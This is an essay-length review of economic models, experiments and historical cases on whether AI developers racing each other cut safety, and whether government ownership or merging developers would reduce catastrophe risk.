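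The basic model assumes that government officials want what is best for society, but Hart and colleagues also consider officials who don't. Contracting is less attractive when companies can bribe officials for generous contracts. Patronage, in which politicians give out public jobs in exchange for support, makes public ownership less attractive. Both problems are less serious than the AI-assisted coup that Hadshar and Davidson worry about.

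AI differs from prisons in other ways. A prison contractor has one customer, the government, which can refuse to renew the contract. An AI developer sells worldwide, and many of the people it might harm have no contract with it. Unlike an AI developer, the prison manager also has no rival, so he cuts costs only to keep the savings.

If one government owned all its domestic developers while a foreign rival remained, it would consider harms to its own citizens that shareholders had ignored, though perhaps not harms to foreigners. The public manager's caution would also be less secure. He is cautious because he gains little by cutting corners, but a government afraid of losing to the rival could promise him a large bonus for winning, which would give him the same incentives as the contractor.

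### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its skill minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

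A team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower does better by overtaking if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose safety up to Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If its lead is at least e, it can be perfectly safe.

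The follower's best reply is to choose safety of Δ/e − Δ, so that it would win if the leader became any more careful. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The probability of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2, it is 80% when e = 1 and 50% when e = 0.4. Making the rivals less hostile can therefore reduce the risk as much as giving the leader a larger lead.

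Adding teams makes a close race more likely. Suppose each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, and e = 1. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is 1/(n + 1), so the average probability of disaster is n/(n + 1), or 67% for two teams and 83% for five. If skill mattered more, with levels ranging from 0 to 2, the average probability for two teams would fall to 42%, because the leader would usually be further ahead.

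*Racing to the precipice* also finds that more information makes the race more dangerous. In the same example, two teams that know neither their own skill nor each other's each choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. If both teams know everyone's skill, the chance rises to 67%, because a leader who can see that a rival is close has to give up almost all its safety. This result applies to teams that choose once and can't respond to what the others do, so it isn't a good argument against letting inspectors into a developer that can still change its plans.

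Merging domestic developers would help only if a domestic rival was limiting the leader's safety. Suppose the leading American company has a domestic rival 0.2 behind with enmity of 0.4, and a foreign rival 0.6 behind with enmity of 1. The domestic rival limits safety to 0.5 and the foreign one to 0.6, so the probability of disaster is 50%. If the government bought both American companies, the risk would fall to 40%. But if the foreign rival was only 0.3 behind, the risk would be 70% with or without the purchase. To reduce that risk, the merged project would have to use its combined resources to increase its lead, or the two countries would have to become less hostile.

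### Whether a worse disaster would deter a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a risk as terrible as human extinction would not make competitors hold back if the disaster would hit all of them equally.

A simplified version has two developers and a single decision. Deploying AGI costs 10, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. Deployment also has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, in which case the winner gets no prize and both developers lose 500, whoever caused it. A developer that deploys first can expect 80 − 10 − 100, or −30. If it waits while its rival deploys, it can expect −100. It therefore deploys, even though both would be better off with the 0 they would get if neither did.

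Making the disaster ten times worse changes the two results to −930 and −1,000. Deploying first is still better by 70, because the loss from disaster appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. He uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational competitors deploy despite an expected loss. The region grows as the disaster gets worse, because more deployments carry an expected loss but the reason to go first remains. In his full model, the players choose when to deploy as the value of the prize changes. He also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", won't slow the race, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

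Tan proposes making the developer liable for the harm and sharing the prize with whoever comes second. In his two-player model, liability eliminates the suicide region when it reaches the total harm to both players, which is twice the loss each suffers. In the simplified example, sharing works if the second developer gets about 44% of the prize, because deploying first then brings no advantage. Bostrom's open global investment model also shares the prize, but it limits any one country to about 20%, well below 44%.

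The argument's weak point is its assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, the comparison is between −30 and 0, and a worse disaster does deter deployment. Tan acknowledges this possibility in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to start racing. Cooperation in that model can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. He thinks this no longer works once a race is under way.

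The cancellation also requires both developers to be equally dangerous. Suppose one developer believes its rival's AI would have a 30% chance of causing the disaster, compared with 20% for its own. Waiting would then leave it 150 worse off, and the worse the disaster, the more reason it would have to race. Two developers could each believe this about the other, and both would think racing was the responsible choice.

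A government that owned all its domestic developers would face the same choice against a foreign state, and Tan's remedies would be harder to apply. A court can make a company pay damages, and a law can make it share its profits. But no court could reliably make one great power compensate another, and sharing the prize would require a treaty that both states expected the winner to honor.

### When two rivals can agree to pause

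A pause is easier to sustain if each developer can watch the other and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, there is a continuing chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

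Each unit of progress a firm makes raises its profits by α, and each unit its rival makes lowers them by β. Suppose both firms are level with safety research, and the hazard of going beyond it is a constant λ. If both pace themselves by advancing only at the speed of safety research, g, their profits grow at g(α − β). If both race at speed 1, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the hazard. Pacing is better for both if λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β).

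Slowing down alone is less attractive. A firm that is slightly ahead can avoid the danger for a while by advancing no faster than safety research. But if its rival is certain to keep racing, the firm gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth, and the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

The two thresholds create three cases. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 1. When the hazard is below 0.5, the firms race, and no promise to pace themselves would last. When it is above 1, both firms always racing is not an equilibrium. In between, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, but that is enough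 to make it race.

Greater risk therefore encourages restraint in this model but discourages it in Tan's. The results differ because a firm in this model can see its rival slow down and reward it by slowing down too. Faster safety research and more patient owners also make pacing more likely.

Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.75, pacing breaks down once a firm can secretly gain a lead that would raise its profits by more than about 30%. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in letting outside evaluators report on unreleased models, which Amodei has also proposed.

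*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models decisions to stop permanently. It assumes that developing AI is dangerous but using finished models is safe. If another month of work would raise all of a firm's later profits by 2%, the firm will continue while that month's chance of disaster is below 2%. When firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop by the time the chance of disaster exceeds this gain. They never stop before a monopolist would, so competition can lead them to take more risk but doesn't have to end in disaster.

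That result requires each firm to trust that the other is rational. If the firms think their rival is too likely to never stop, both race until there is a disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small.

When trust is moderate, faster detection doesn't always help firms stop. A firm that would quickly learn its rival had stopped can safely continue until then. But if both firms wait for the other to stop first, neither does. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still. An agreement to halt would therefore be more reliable if it set a date for both firms to stop together.

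Fudenberg and Koh suggest that these models may also apply to competition between the United States and China. If one government owned every American developer, an agreement would require only two parties to trust each other, instead of half a dozen. A government might also value its citizens' lives, so it would have more than profits to lose, which would make pacing easier to sustain.

However, a state project could be harder to observe than a company that regularly sells its latest models. A rival's progress might also hurt governments more than companies, because it could threaten their security. In the model, this increases β, which makes a joint pause attractive at lower levels of hazard but doesn't change the threshold for stopping alone. If β rose from 1 to 1.8 in the numerical example, the range of hazards in which both racing and pacing are possible would widen from 0.5–1 to 0.1–1.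 Trust between the two states would therefore matter in many more situations.

### How much of the racing comes from rivalry

A developer without rivals might still move too fast, because it wants its profits soon and ignores some of the danger to others. Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He models a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but can also mean spending longer with a dangerous model.

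In Gan's model, one of N competing companies would accept an extra month's delay only if it reduced the total hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here r is the monthly rate at which companies discount future profits. A month's lead improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize by a factor that depends on κ, and π is the prize's share of everything that the companies stand to gain. The first term contains N because each company counts only one Nth of the danger that its speed adds. The second term reflects what a company can gain by taking the prize from its rivals.

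With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, a competing company accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by more than about 8.3%. If the companies followed a common rule that served their joint interests, they would accept any month's delay that reduced the hazard by more than 0.25%, because one company's gain from winning would be another's loss. A competing company therefore demands about 33 times as much safety in return for the same delay.

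| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five competing companies | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three competing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two competing companies | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

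The share of the danger that comes from rivalry depends on the order of the calculation. If speed first stops affecting who wins, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If each company instead first has to count all the danger that its own research adds, the probability falls to 33%, which leaves 39% of the reduction attributable to rivalry. The average of the two shares is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the corresponding figures are 69%, 20% and 44%. Rivalry is a major cause of the danger in most of these calculations, but not always the larger of the two causes.

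The large share for rivalry also results partly from how Gan chose his numbers. He takes the 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. He then chooses κ so that the model produces this behaviour. Impatience and the neglect of danger to others can't explain all of this speed, so rivalry has to explain the rest. If the takeoff were shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ would produce the assumed behaviour.

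The model is still useful for comparing policies. If only one company slowed to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals would reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%, compared with 6% if all three followed the rule. If all three raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, they would also do capability research faster, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Voluntary commitments that do not limit speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, would therefore do little to slow the race.

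Gan leaves out foreign rivals, but his equation gives a rough idea of what would happen if a government merged its companies while one foreign rival remained. Suppose three American companies compete with one similar Chinese company. Merging the American companies reduces the number of competitors from four to two. In the table, the probability of catastrophe then falls from 81% to 53%, which is a large improvement, but most of the danger remains. A common rule covering both countries would lower the probability far more.

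This estimate assumes that the total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many projects there are. Gan also considers a version in which each project adds its own fixed amount of danger. In that version, a company demands almost the same amount of safety in return for a month's delay with four competitors (about 8.0%) as with two (about 7.5%). The merger would therefore hardly slow anyone down, though having fewer dangerous projects would still reduce the risk.

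The merged project might also use the computing power of all three companies. In Gan's model, tripling computing power makes research about 70% faster at any given level of capability. The comparison also leaves out China's response to a merger, which Forethought considers one of the main uncertainties.

### Merging companies or adding a public one

In Gan's model, each additional company brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that the firms in an industry share a fixed pool of resources, and that each firm divides its share between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives.

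Their model also has a critical number of firms, below which each firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI. Above that number, firms continue to race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, because a rival's disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part. This reasoning, which resembles Tan's, may help explain why some company leaders ask for regulation while investing heavily in the race, since rules that bind everyone would relieve the pressure on each of them.

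Extra resources for each firm always make AGI arrive sooner in this model, but their effect on its safety depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, extra resources can leave firms more room to invest in safety as well as speed when there are few competitors. This is an argument for merging companies and then funding the merged company generously. Limiting computing power might make AGI less safe in a small industry. Foreign rivals also count as competitors, so a domestic merger would bring the industry below the critical number only if there were few developers abroad.

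A merger isn't always an improvement. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) also finds that the advantage of going first can make firms release AI too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But in its model, firms may instead delay entering the market to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense, which can leave too few competitors.

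Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government could sometimes improve matters by adding a developer of its own, without taking over any company. A public project that put safety before speed would compete with private firms, but it would threaten them less than another firm that prioritized speed, and they might become more cautious.

Private firms would respond this way only if they believed that the public project would stay cautious. Gan's results also suggest that the response could be weak. In his model, when one of three or more companies slows down slightly, its rivals' reaction depends on the size of the prize, and they may even speed up. With only two competitors, the other always slows at least a little. Restraint by one national project facing one foreign rival might therefore achieve more than the same restraint by one company among many.

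## Experiments and data on whether racing makes people less careful

In the race models, developers work out what a lead is worth to them and give up safety accordingly, but real people may not behave that way. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on real AI companies, so researchers have paid volunteers to race in simple games and have studied scientists who were already racing each other.

### A race between two imaginary companies

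In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of strangers represented rival companies in a technological race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan for a final round. After every round, the players saw what the other had done and how far each company had got.

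The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 extra points each round, but it raised the winner's risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything the winner had earned in the race. Losers faced no such risk. The winner's risk was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the condition. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

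Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Of these, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. The table shows how often they chose Unsafe from the second round on. It also shows the average points players would earn under the rules if they made the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
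|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

With a maximum risk of 10%, players faced no real dilemma, because two who always chose Unsafe would earn slightly more than two who always chose Safe. The other two conditions were races to the bottom. Both players would do much better if both always chose Safe, but a player whose rival always chose Unsafe would do even worse by staying Safe than by choosing Unsafe too. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a single Unsafe choice was also enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carried a risk of only 10% and raised the player's expected earnings from 59 points to 99.

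Players chose Unsafe more than half the time in all three conditions, and the level of risk had only a weak effect on their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but there was no measurable difference. In the 10% condition, which they added later, players chose Unsafe about eight percentage points more often, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

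### Matching a rival and falling behind

The rival's last move mattered more. If a player who has just chosen Safe and is roughly level in the race has a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe, the main estimate puts that chance at about 65% after the rival chose Unsafe. But in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the chance rises only to about 57%, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance. The players' general appetite for risk, measured in a gambling task before the race, did not predict their choices.

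The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. When both had just chosen Unsafe, the player who was ahead was estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that averages over these situations, trailing players were no more likely to choose Unsafe than leading ones. Unsafe choices also put players in the lead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that produced it.

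The evidence for matching is therefore stronger, although Fernández Domingos and Han chose the analyses behind both results after seeing that their original predictions had failed. Matching is partly good news, because players also tended to answer a Safe choice with a Safe one. The agreements to pace development in Fudenberg and Koh's model depend on this kind of response and on each side being able to see the other's actions.

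The experiment cannot show whether rivalry made people less careful, because everyone had a rival and the prize never changed. Some volunteers might have chosen Unsafe just as often when working alone, since it was faster and paid more. Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a reckless AI developer could harm millions of people who had no part in the decision. Concern for those people might make a real developer more careful than these players, or it might be less careful because others would bear most of the harm. A £2 prize is also a poor guide to how a board would behave with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake and lawyers, regulators and a reputation to consider.

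### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The table shows the percentage of Unsafe choices for five of the models. Each model's figure comes from only ten races, and the human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
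|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose Unsafe in 22% and 33% of the first five rounds, respectively. Opus 5 did so almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Given its overall rate, it probably also rarely chose Unsafe at 60%. If so, Opus 5, unlike people, made roughly the best choice for both players together at each level of risk.

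A standard model, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population, predicts Unsafe rates of 99%, 98% and 2% in the three conditions. The people and models in the table changed their behaviour much less sharply. The formal race models assume precise calculation, so they may also exaggerate how strongly behaviour responds to the size of the danger.

Pham and colleagues also ran races between three, four and five companies, using two small OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4 nano the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither showed the steady rise in recklessness that Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict as competitors joined. But adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round and made the instructions longer, so these races don't isolate the effect of the number of companies,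 and they are weak evidence about whether merging developers would make them safer.

In these larger races, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. This fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. But the pattern reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as fairly tolerant of risk. GPT-5.4 nano behaved much the same in every position.

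For both models, a description of this kind mattered more than the company's position in the race. Describing the executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points across the models that received such descriptions. It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models respond to instructions than of how companies behave when they have rivals.

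### Whether competition makes people behave worse

To measure the effect of competition, researchers need a comparison group that isn't competing. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) made 45 such comparisons in *Competition and moral behavior*. They invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, each with a competitive and a non-competitive version. They randomly assigned 18,123 volunteers from Prolific to the 45 designs, about 400 to each.

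In one design, volunteers solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, earning 10p for each correct answer they claimed. In the competitive version, they also received 70p if they claimed more than another randomly chosen volunteer. The team measured how much people exaggerated. In another design, people did a dull computer task, and in the competitive version the fastest of 25 won £10. Everyone then decided how much of 50p to give to charity. Other designs measured generosity towards fellow participants.

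On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.085 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals typically differ). By convention, even an effect of 0.2 counts as small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average competitor behaved about as well as someone at the 47th percentile of those who were not competing. The estimate shrinks to about 0.065 after allowing for four designs in which the competitive and non-competitive groups had different dropout rates. Huber and colleagues found no convincing effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly.

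The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. The true effect had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three in ten designs and worsen it by more than 0.2 in about one in four. Any single experiment, including the AI race game, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

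Some of these designs may resemble AI development more than others. In 26 of the 45, the immoral act could help a person win, as skipping a safety test can help a company. The effect was not clearly larger in those 26 than in the rest, but 45 designs are too few to detect a moderate difference between the groups.

These results count against the view that competition generally corrupts people. They are weaker evidence against the race models, which require only that people compete for a large prize, not that they become less moral. The volunteers had little to gain and were competing against strangers they would never meet. An executive who has spent years competing with a particular rival might care much more about the outcome.

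### Scientists racing to publish

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied races among structural biologists, whose careers were at stake. These scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the team that publishes first gets most of the credit. Few other fields have such good records of both speed and care. Teams deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records when they collected their data and when they submitted the finished structure. The archive also holds objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the data can show and how well the proposed shape fits the data.

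Because Hill and Stein could not directly observe how much competition each team expected, they estimated how important each protein looked beforehand, using what scientists already knew about it to predict how often others would cite the result. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with those at the 10th. Teams working on the more important proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a late-stage race with another team. They finished more than two months sooner, and the quality of their structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. This difference in quality is roughly eight times as large as the average effect of competition on moral behaviour, although the two studies measured very different things.

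Important proteins may be harder to solve, but adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap only to about 0.6 standard deviations. In an earlier version of the paper, Hill and Stein (2024) also compared human proteins with those of other organisms. Human proteins attract more competition and are slightly less complex, yet their structures were more than 0.2 standard deviations worse. Differences between laboratories explain part of the gap between more and less important proteins, which falls to about half a standard deviation among projects with the same lead scientist. The difference in speed is then no longer statistically clear.

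Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition researchers from several fields imagined facing on a project. Those who imagined more competition expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. The answers were hypothetical, but they support the view that the fear of losing a race causes some of the rushing.

The damage in structural biology was mostly repairable, because later teams usually solved the important proteins again and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, and that it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. The benefit of haste was that science got the first version of an important structure sooner. An AI developer could similarly repair many faults by releasing a better model, but not if the first model escaped human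 control or helped someone start an epidemic. The same amount of haste could therefore do far more harm in AI.

### Publicly funded scientists with less reason to race

None of these experiments included a player who represented a government, but researchers could easily add one to the AI race game. Some players could act as officials whose pay depended on the earnings of both companies, or of a group of bystanders. Researchers could then see whether the officials chose Safe more often and whether their rivals followed. For now, the most relevant evidence on ownership comes from a group of scientists in the Protein Data Bank.

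Structural-genomics groups are federally funded teams that determine the structures of a wide variety of proteins to make later discoveries easier. They produced about 4,200 of the 20,434 structures in Hill and Stein's main sample. Publishing first matters less to them than to other scientists. Only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80% for other scientists.

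If quality fell with importance only because important proteins are harder to solve, it should fall by the same amount among structural-genomics groups and scientists competing for credit. Hill and Stein found that it fell more steeply among the scientists competing for credit, and that the structural-genomics groups did better work on the most important proteins. This is good evidence that the reward for being first causes some of the decline in quality, though the groups may differ in other ways. For example, scientists who care less about fame may be more likely to join a structural-genomics group, or such groups may have better methods for difficult proteins.

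The comparison supports part of the case for government control. A public funder created teams that worked more carefully in a field where others were racing, which suggests that a public AI project could be cautious too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' proposal for a public developer alongside private ones depends on that possibility. It also depends on the private firms becoming more careful in response, which this comparison does not test.

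But public money alone did not make the difference. The scientists who rushed included university researchers as well as people in industry, and many university laboratories also depend on government grants. Those researchers still needed to publish first to win promotion and their next grant, while the structural-genomics groups had a different task and could succeed without beating anyone. Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, similarly concludes from the research that competition for prestige need not produce hurried, inferior work if researchers' incentives change.

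If political leaders told a government-led AI project to reach AGI before China, its scientists would have much the same reason to hurry as a university team that fears a rival will publish first. If they instead gave it a secure budget and judged it on careful work, it would be more like the structural-genomics groups. A private company could also reward its staff for care, but pressure from investors and rivals would make this harder to sustain, so a government would have an advantage only if it didn't also demand to be first.

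## Public and private projects compared in other fields

Public and private organisations have done similar work in several other fields, and comparing them gives some idea of how much ownership matters. No case completely isolates the effect of ownership, because contracts, competition and regulators usually differ too. The atomic bomb, the human genome and SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket are mainly evidence about speed and cost, while nuclear plants and water utilities are better evidence about safety.

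### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project is the best-known example of a government developing a dangerous new technology quickly. The US Army took charge of it in 1942 and tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. It cost about $2 billion, or roughly 0.3% of American GDP in the years it ran.

Private organisations did much of the work on the Manhattan Project. DuPont designed and built the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, while subsidiaries of Eastman Kodak and Union Carbide ran uranium plants in Tennessee. The University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. The government owned the plants and decided what to build. It also paid for several methods of making bomb fuel at once, because nobody knew which would work. A company would have struggled to justify that spending to its shareholders. DuPont charged a fee of one dollar on top of its costs, and the government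 agreed to cover the company's losses and any claims against it.

Congress hardly oversaw the Manhattan Project. When a Senate committee under Harry Truman began to ask about Hanford in 1943, the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. In 1944, officials briefed a handful of congressional leaders, who got the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. The secrecy probably saved time, but it also meant that almost nobody outside the project could question its goal or risks.

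The Manhattan Project is hard to learn from, mainly because there was no private bomb project to compare it with. The Army also had wartime priority for labour and materials, and it could recruit many of the world's best physicists, some of whom had fled the Nazis. A peacetime government AI project would have to compete with companies for researchers and chips.

The Manhattan Project is a poor example of restraint. Its scientists had feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that the German programme was far behind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed. Removing a rival therefore doesn't guarantee that a government will slow down, although the war with Japan gave the US government another reason to continue.

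### The human genome

In the 1990s a publicly funded project and a company raced to read the whole sequence of human DNA. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In May 1998 a new company called Celera, led by the scientist Craig Venter, set out to do the job in three years. The public project then moved its deadline up from 2005 to 2003. It also decided to release a rough draft first, although it had originally aimed for a nearly perfect sequence. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped at its incomplete draft, and the public project finished in April 2003.

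*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) notes that many observers credit Celera with speeding up the public project. If they are right, competition from a private company made the public project faster but, for a while, less thorough. The haste did little harm, because the public scientists filled in the gaps later.

Celera's race with the public project is better evidence that a company can speed up a public project than that it could have done the whole job for a tenth of the price. People often compare the roughly $300 million that Celera spent with the public project's cost of roughly $3 billion, but the larger figure covers more than a decade of work, including maps and methods that other scientists could use. Celera also used the public project's data for its own draft.

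Celera also restricted what others could do with its results. The public project posted its data online within 24 hours of sequencing. Celera let people view its data, but from 2001 to 2003 it charged companies substantial fees and required them to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery based on a gene that only Celera had sequenced. Once the public project sequenced the same gene, anyone could use it freely.

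Williams measured how much these restrictions held back later research. Celera held 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes under its terms for some time. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on how each of these genes affects human traits or diseases, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

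The main alternative explanation is that Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with. Williams also examined whether research on a gene increased after the restrictions ended, and whether genes that Celera held for longer attracted less research. Among Celera's genes, signs of a gene's likely value did not predict when the public project would sequence it and end the restriction, so the length of the restriction was close to random. She estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%, and the effect persisted after the restrictions ended.

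This was a large effect on a small part of the genome. If Celera's genes were otherwise typical, a loss of 20% to 30% of the research on 6% of all genes would come to less than 2% of the total. Having the whole genome even a few months earlier could have been worth more than that. Williams doesn't estimate the benefit of Celera's entry, but she suggests that a lump-sum reward might have been better than the restrictions. A government could have offered one by paying Celera to release its data.

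A company that controls access to a frontier model could similarly discourage outside research. But a government-led AI project might be no more open. The Human Genome Project published all its results because its purpose was to help other scientists. A state project that aimed to give one country a strategic lead would probably be more like the Manhattan Project, which kept its results secret because its purpose was military. Some secrecy might also be sensible, since anyone can misuse a published model in ways that aren't possible with a published gene.

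### The Falcon 9 rocket

In 2010 NASA estimated what it would have cost to develop the Falcon 9 under different kinds of management. It used a model that estimates cost from a rocket's weight, its technical details and assumptions about how the project is managed. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) contains the original figures and a revised set. The table compares them with the roughly $390 million that SpaceX reported spending and NASA verified. That sum includes $90 million for the smaller Falcon 1, which contributed to the Falcon 9's design.

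| Estimate | Cost in millions of 2010 dollars | Multiple of SpaceX's reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original, traditional NASA approach | 3,977 | 10.2 |
| Original, more commercial approach | 1,695 | 4.3 |
| Revised, cost-plus contract | 1,383 | 3.5 |
| Revised, fixed-price contract | 443 | 1.1 |

The tenfold gap in the top row rests on poor information. NASA staff later visited SpaceX and corrected their inputs. Among other things, they had underestimated how much of the rocket came from the Falcon 1 or used off-the-shelf parts. Their estimate for a traditional project then fell by almost two thirds, even though it now included a second test rocket.

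Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays whatever the work costs plus a fee, while under a fixed-price contract, the company bears any overrun. The two revised estimates differ by $939 million, but about half of the gap arises because the fixed-price figure leaves out the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for surprises. The rest reflects NASA's assumptions that a fixed-price project would have no government oversight, which NASA weighted most heavily, as well as leaner management, steadier requirements and a more efficient team.

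The model therefore estimates what a commercial approach would save if it worked as intended. SpaceX's actual spending is the evidence that it did work, but NASA never analysed in detail why that spending was so low. SpaceX credited its small workforce and its practice of making parts itself, since it estimated that each dollar sent to a subcontractor cost $3 to $5 in added overheads and profit. Many private aerospace firms lack these features.

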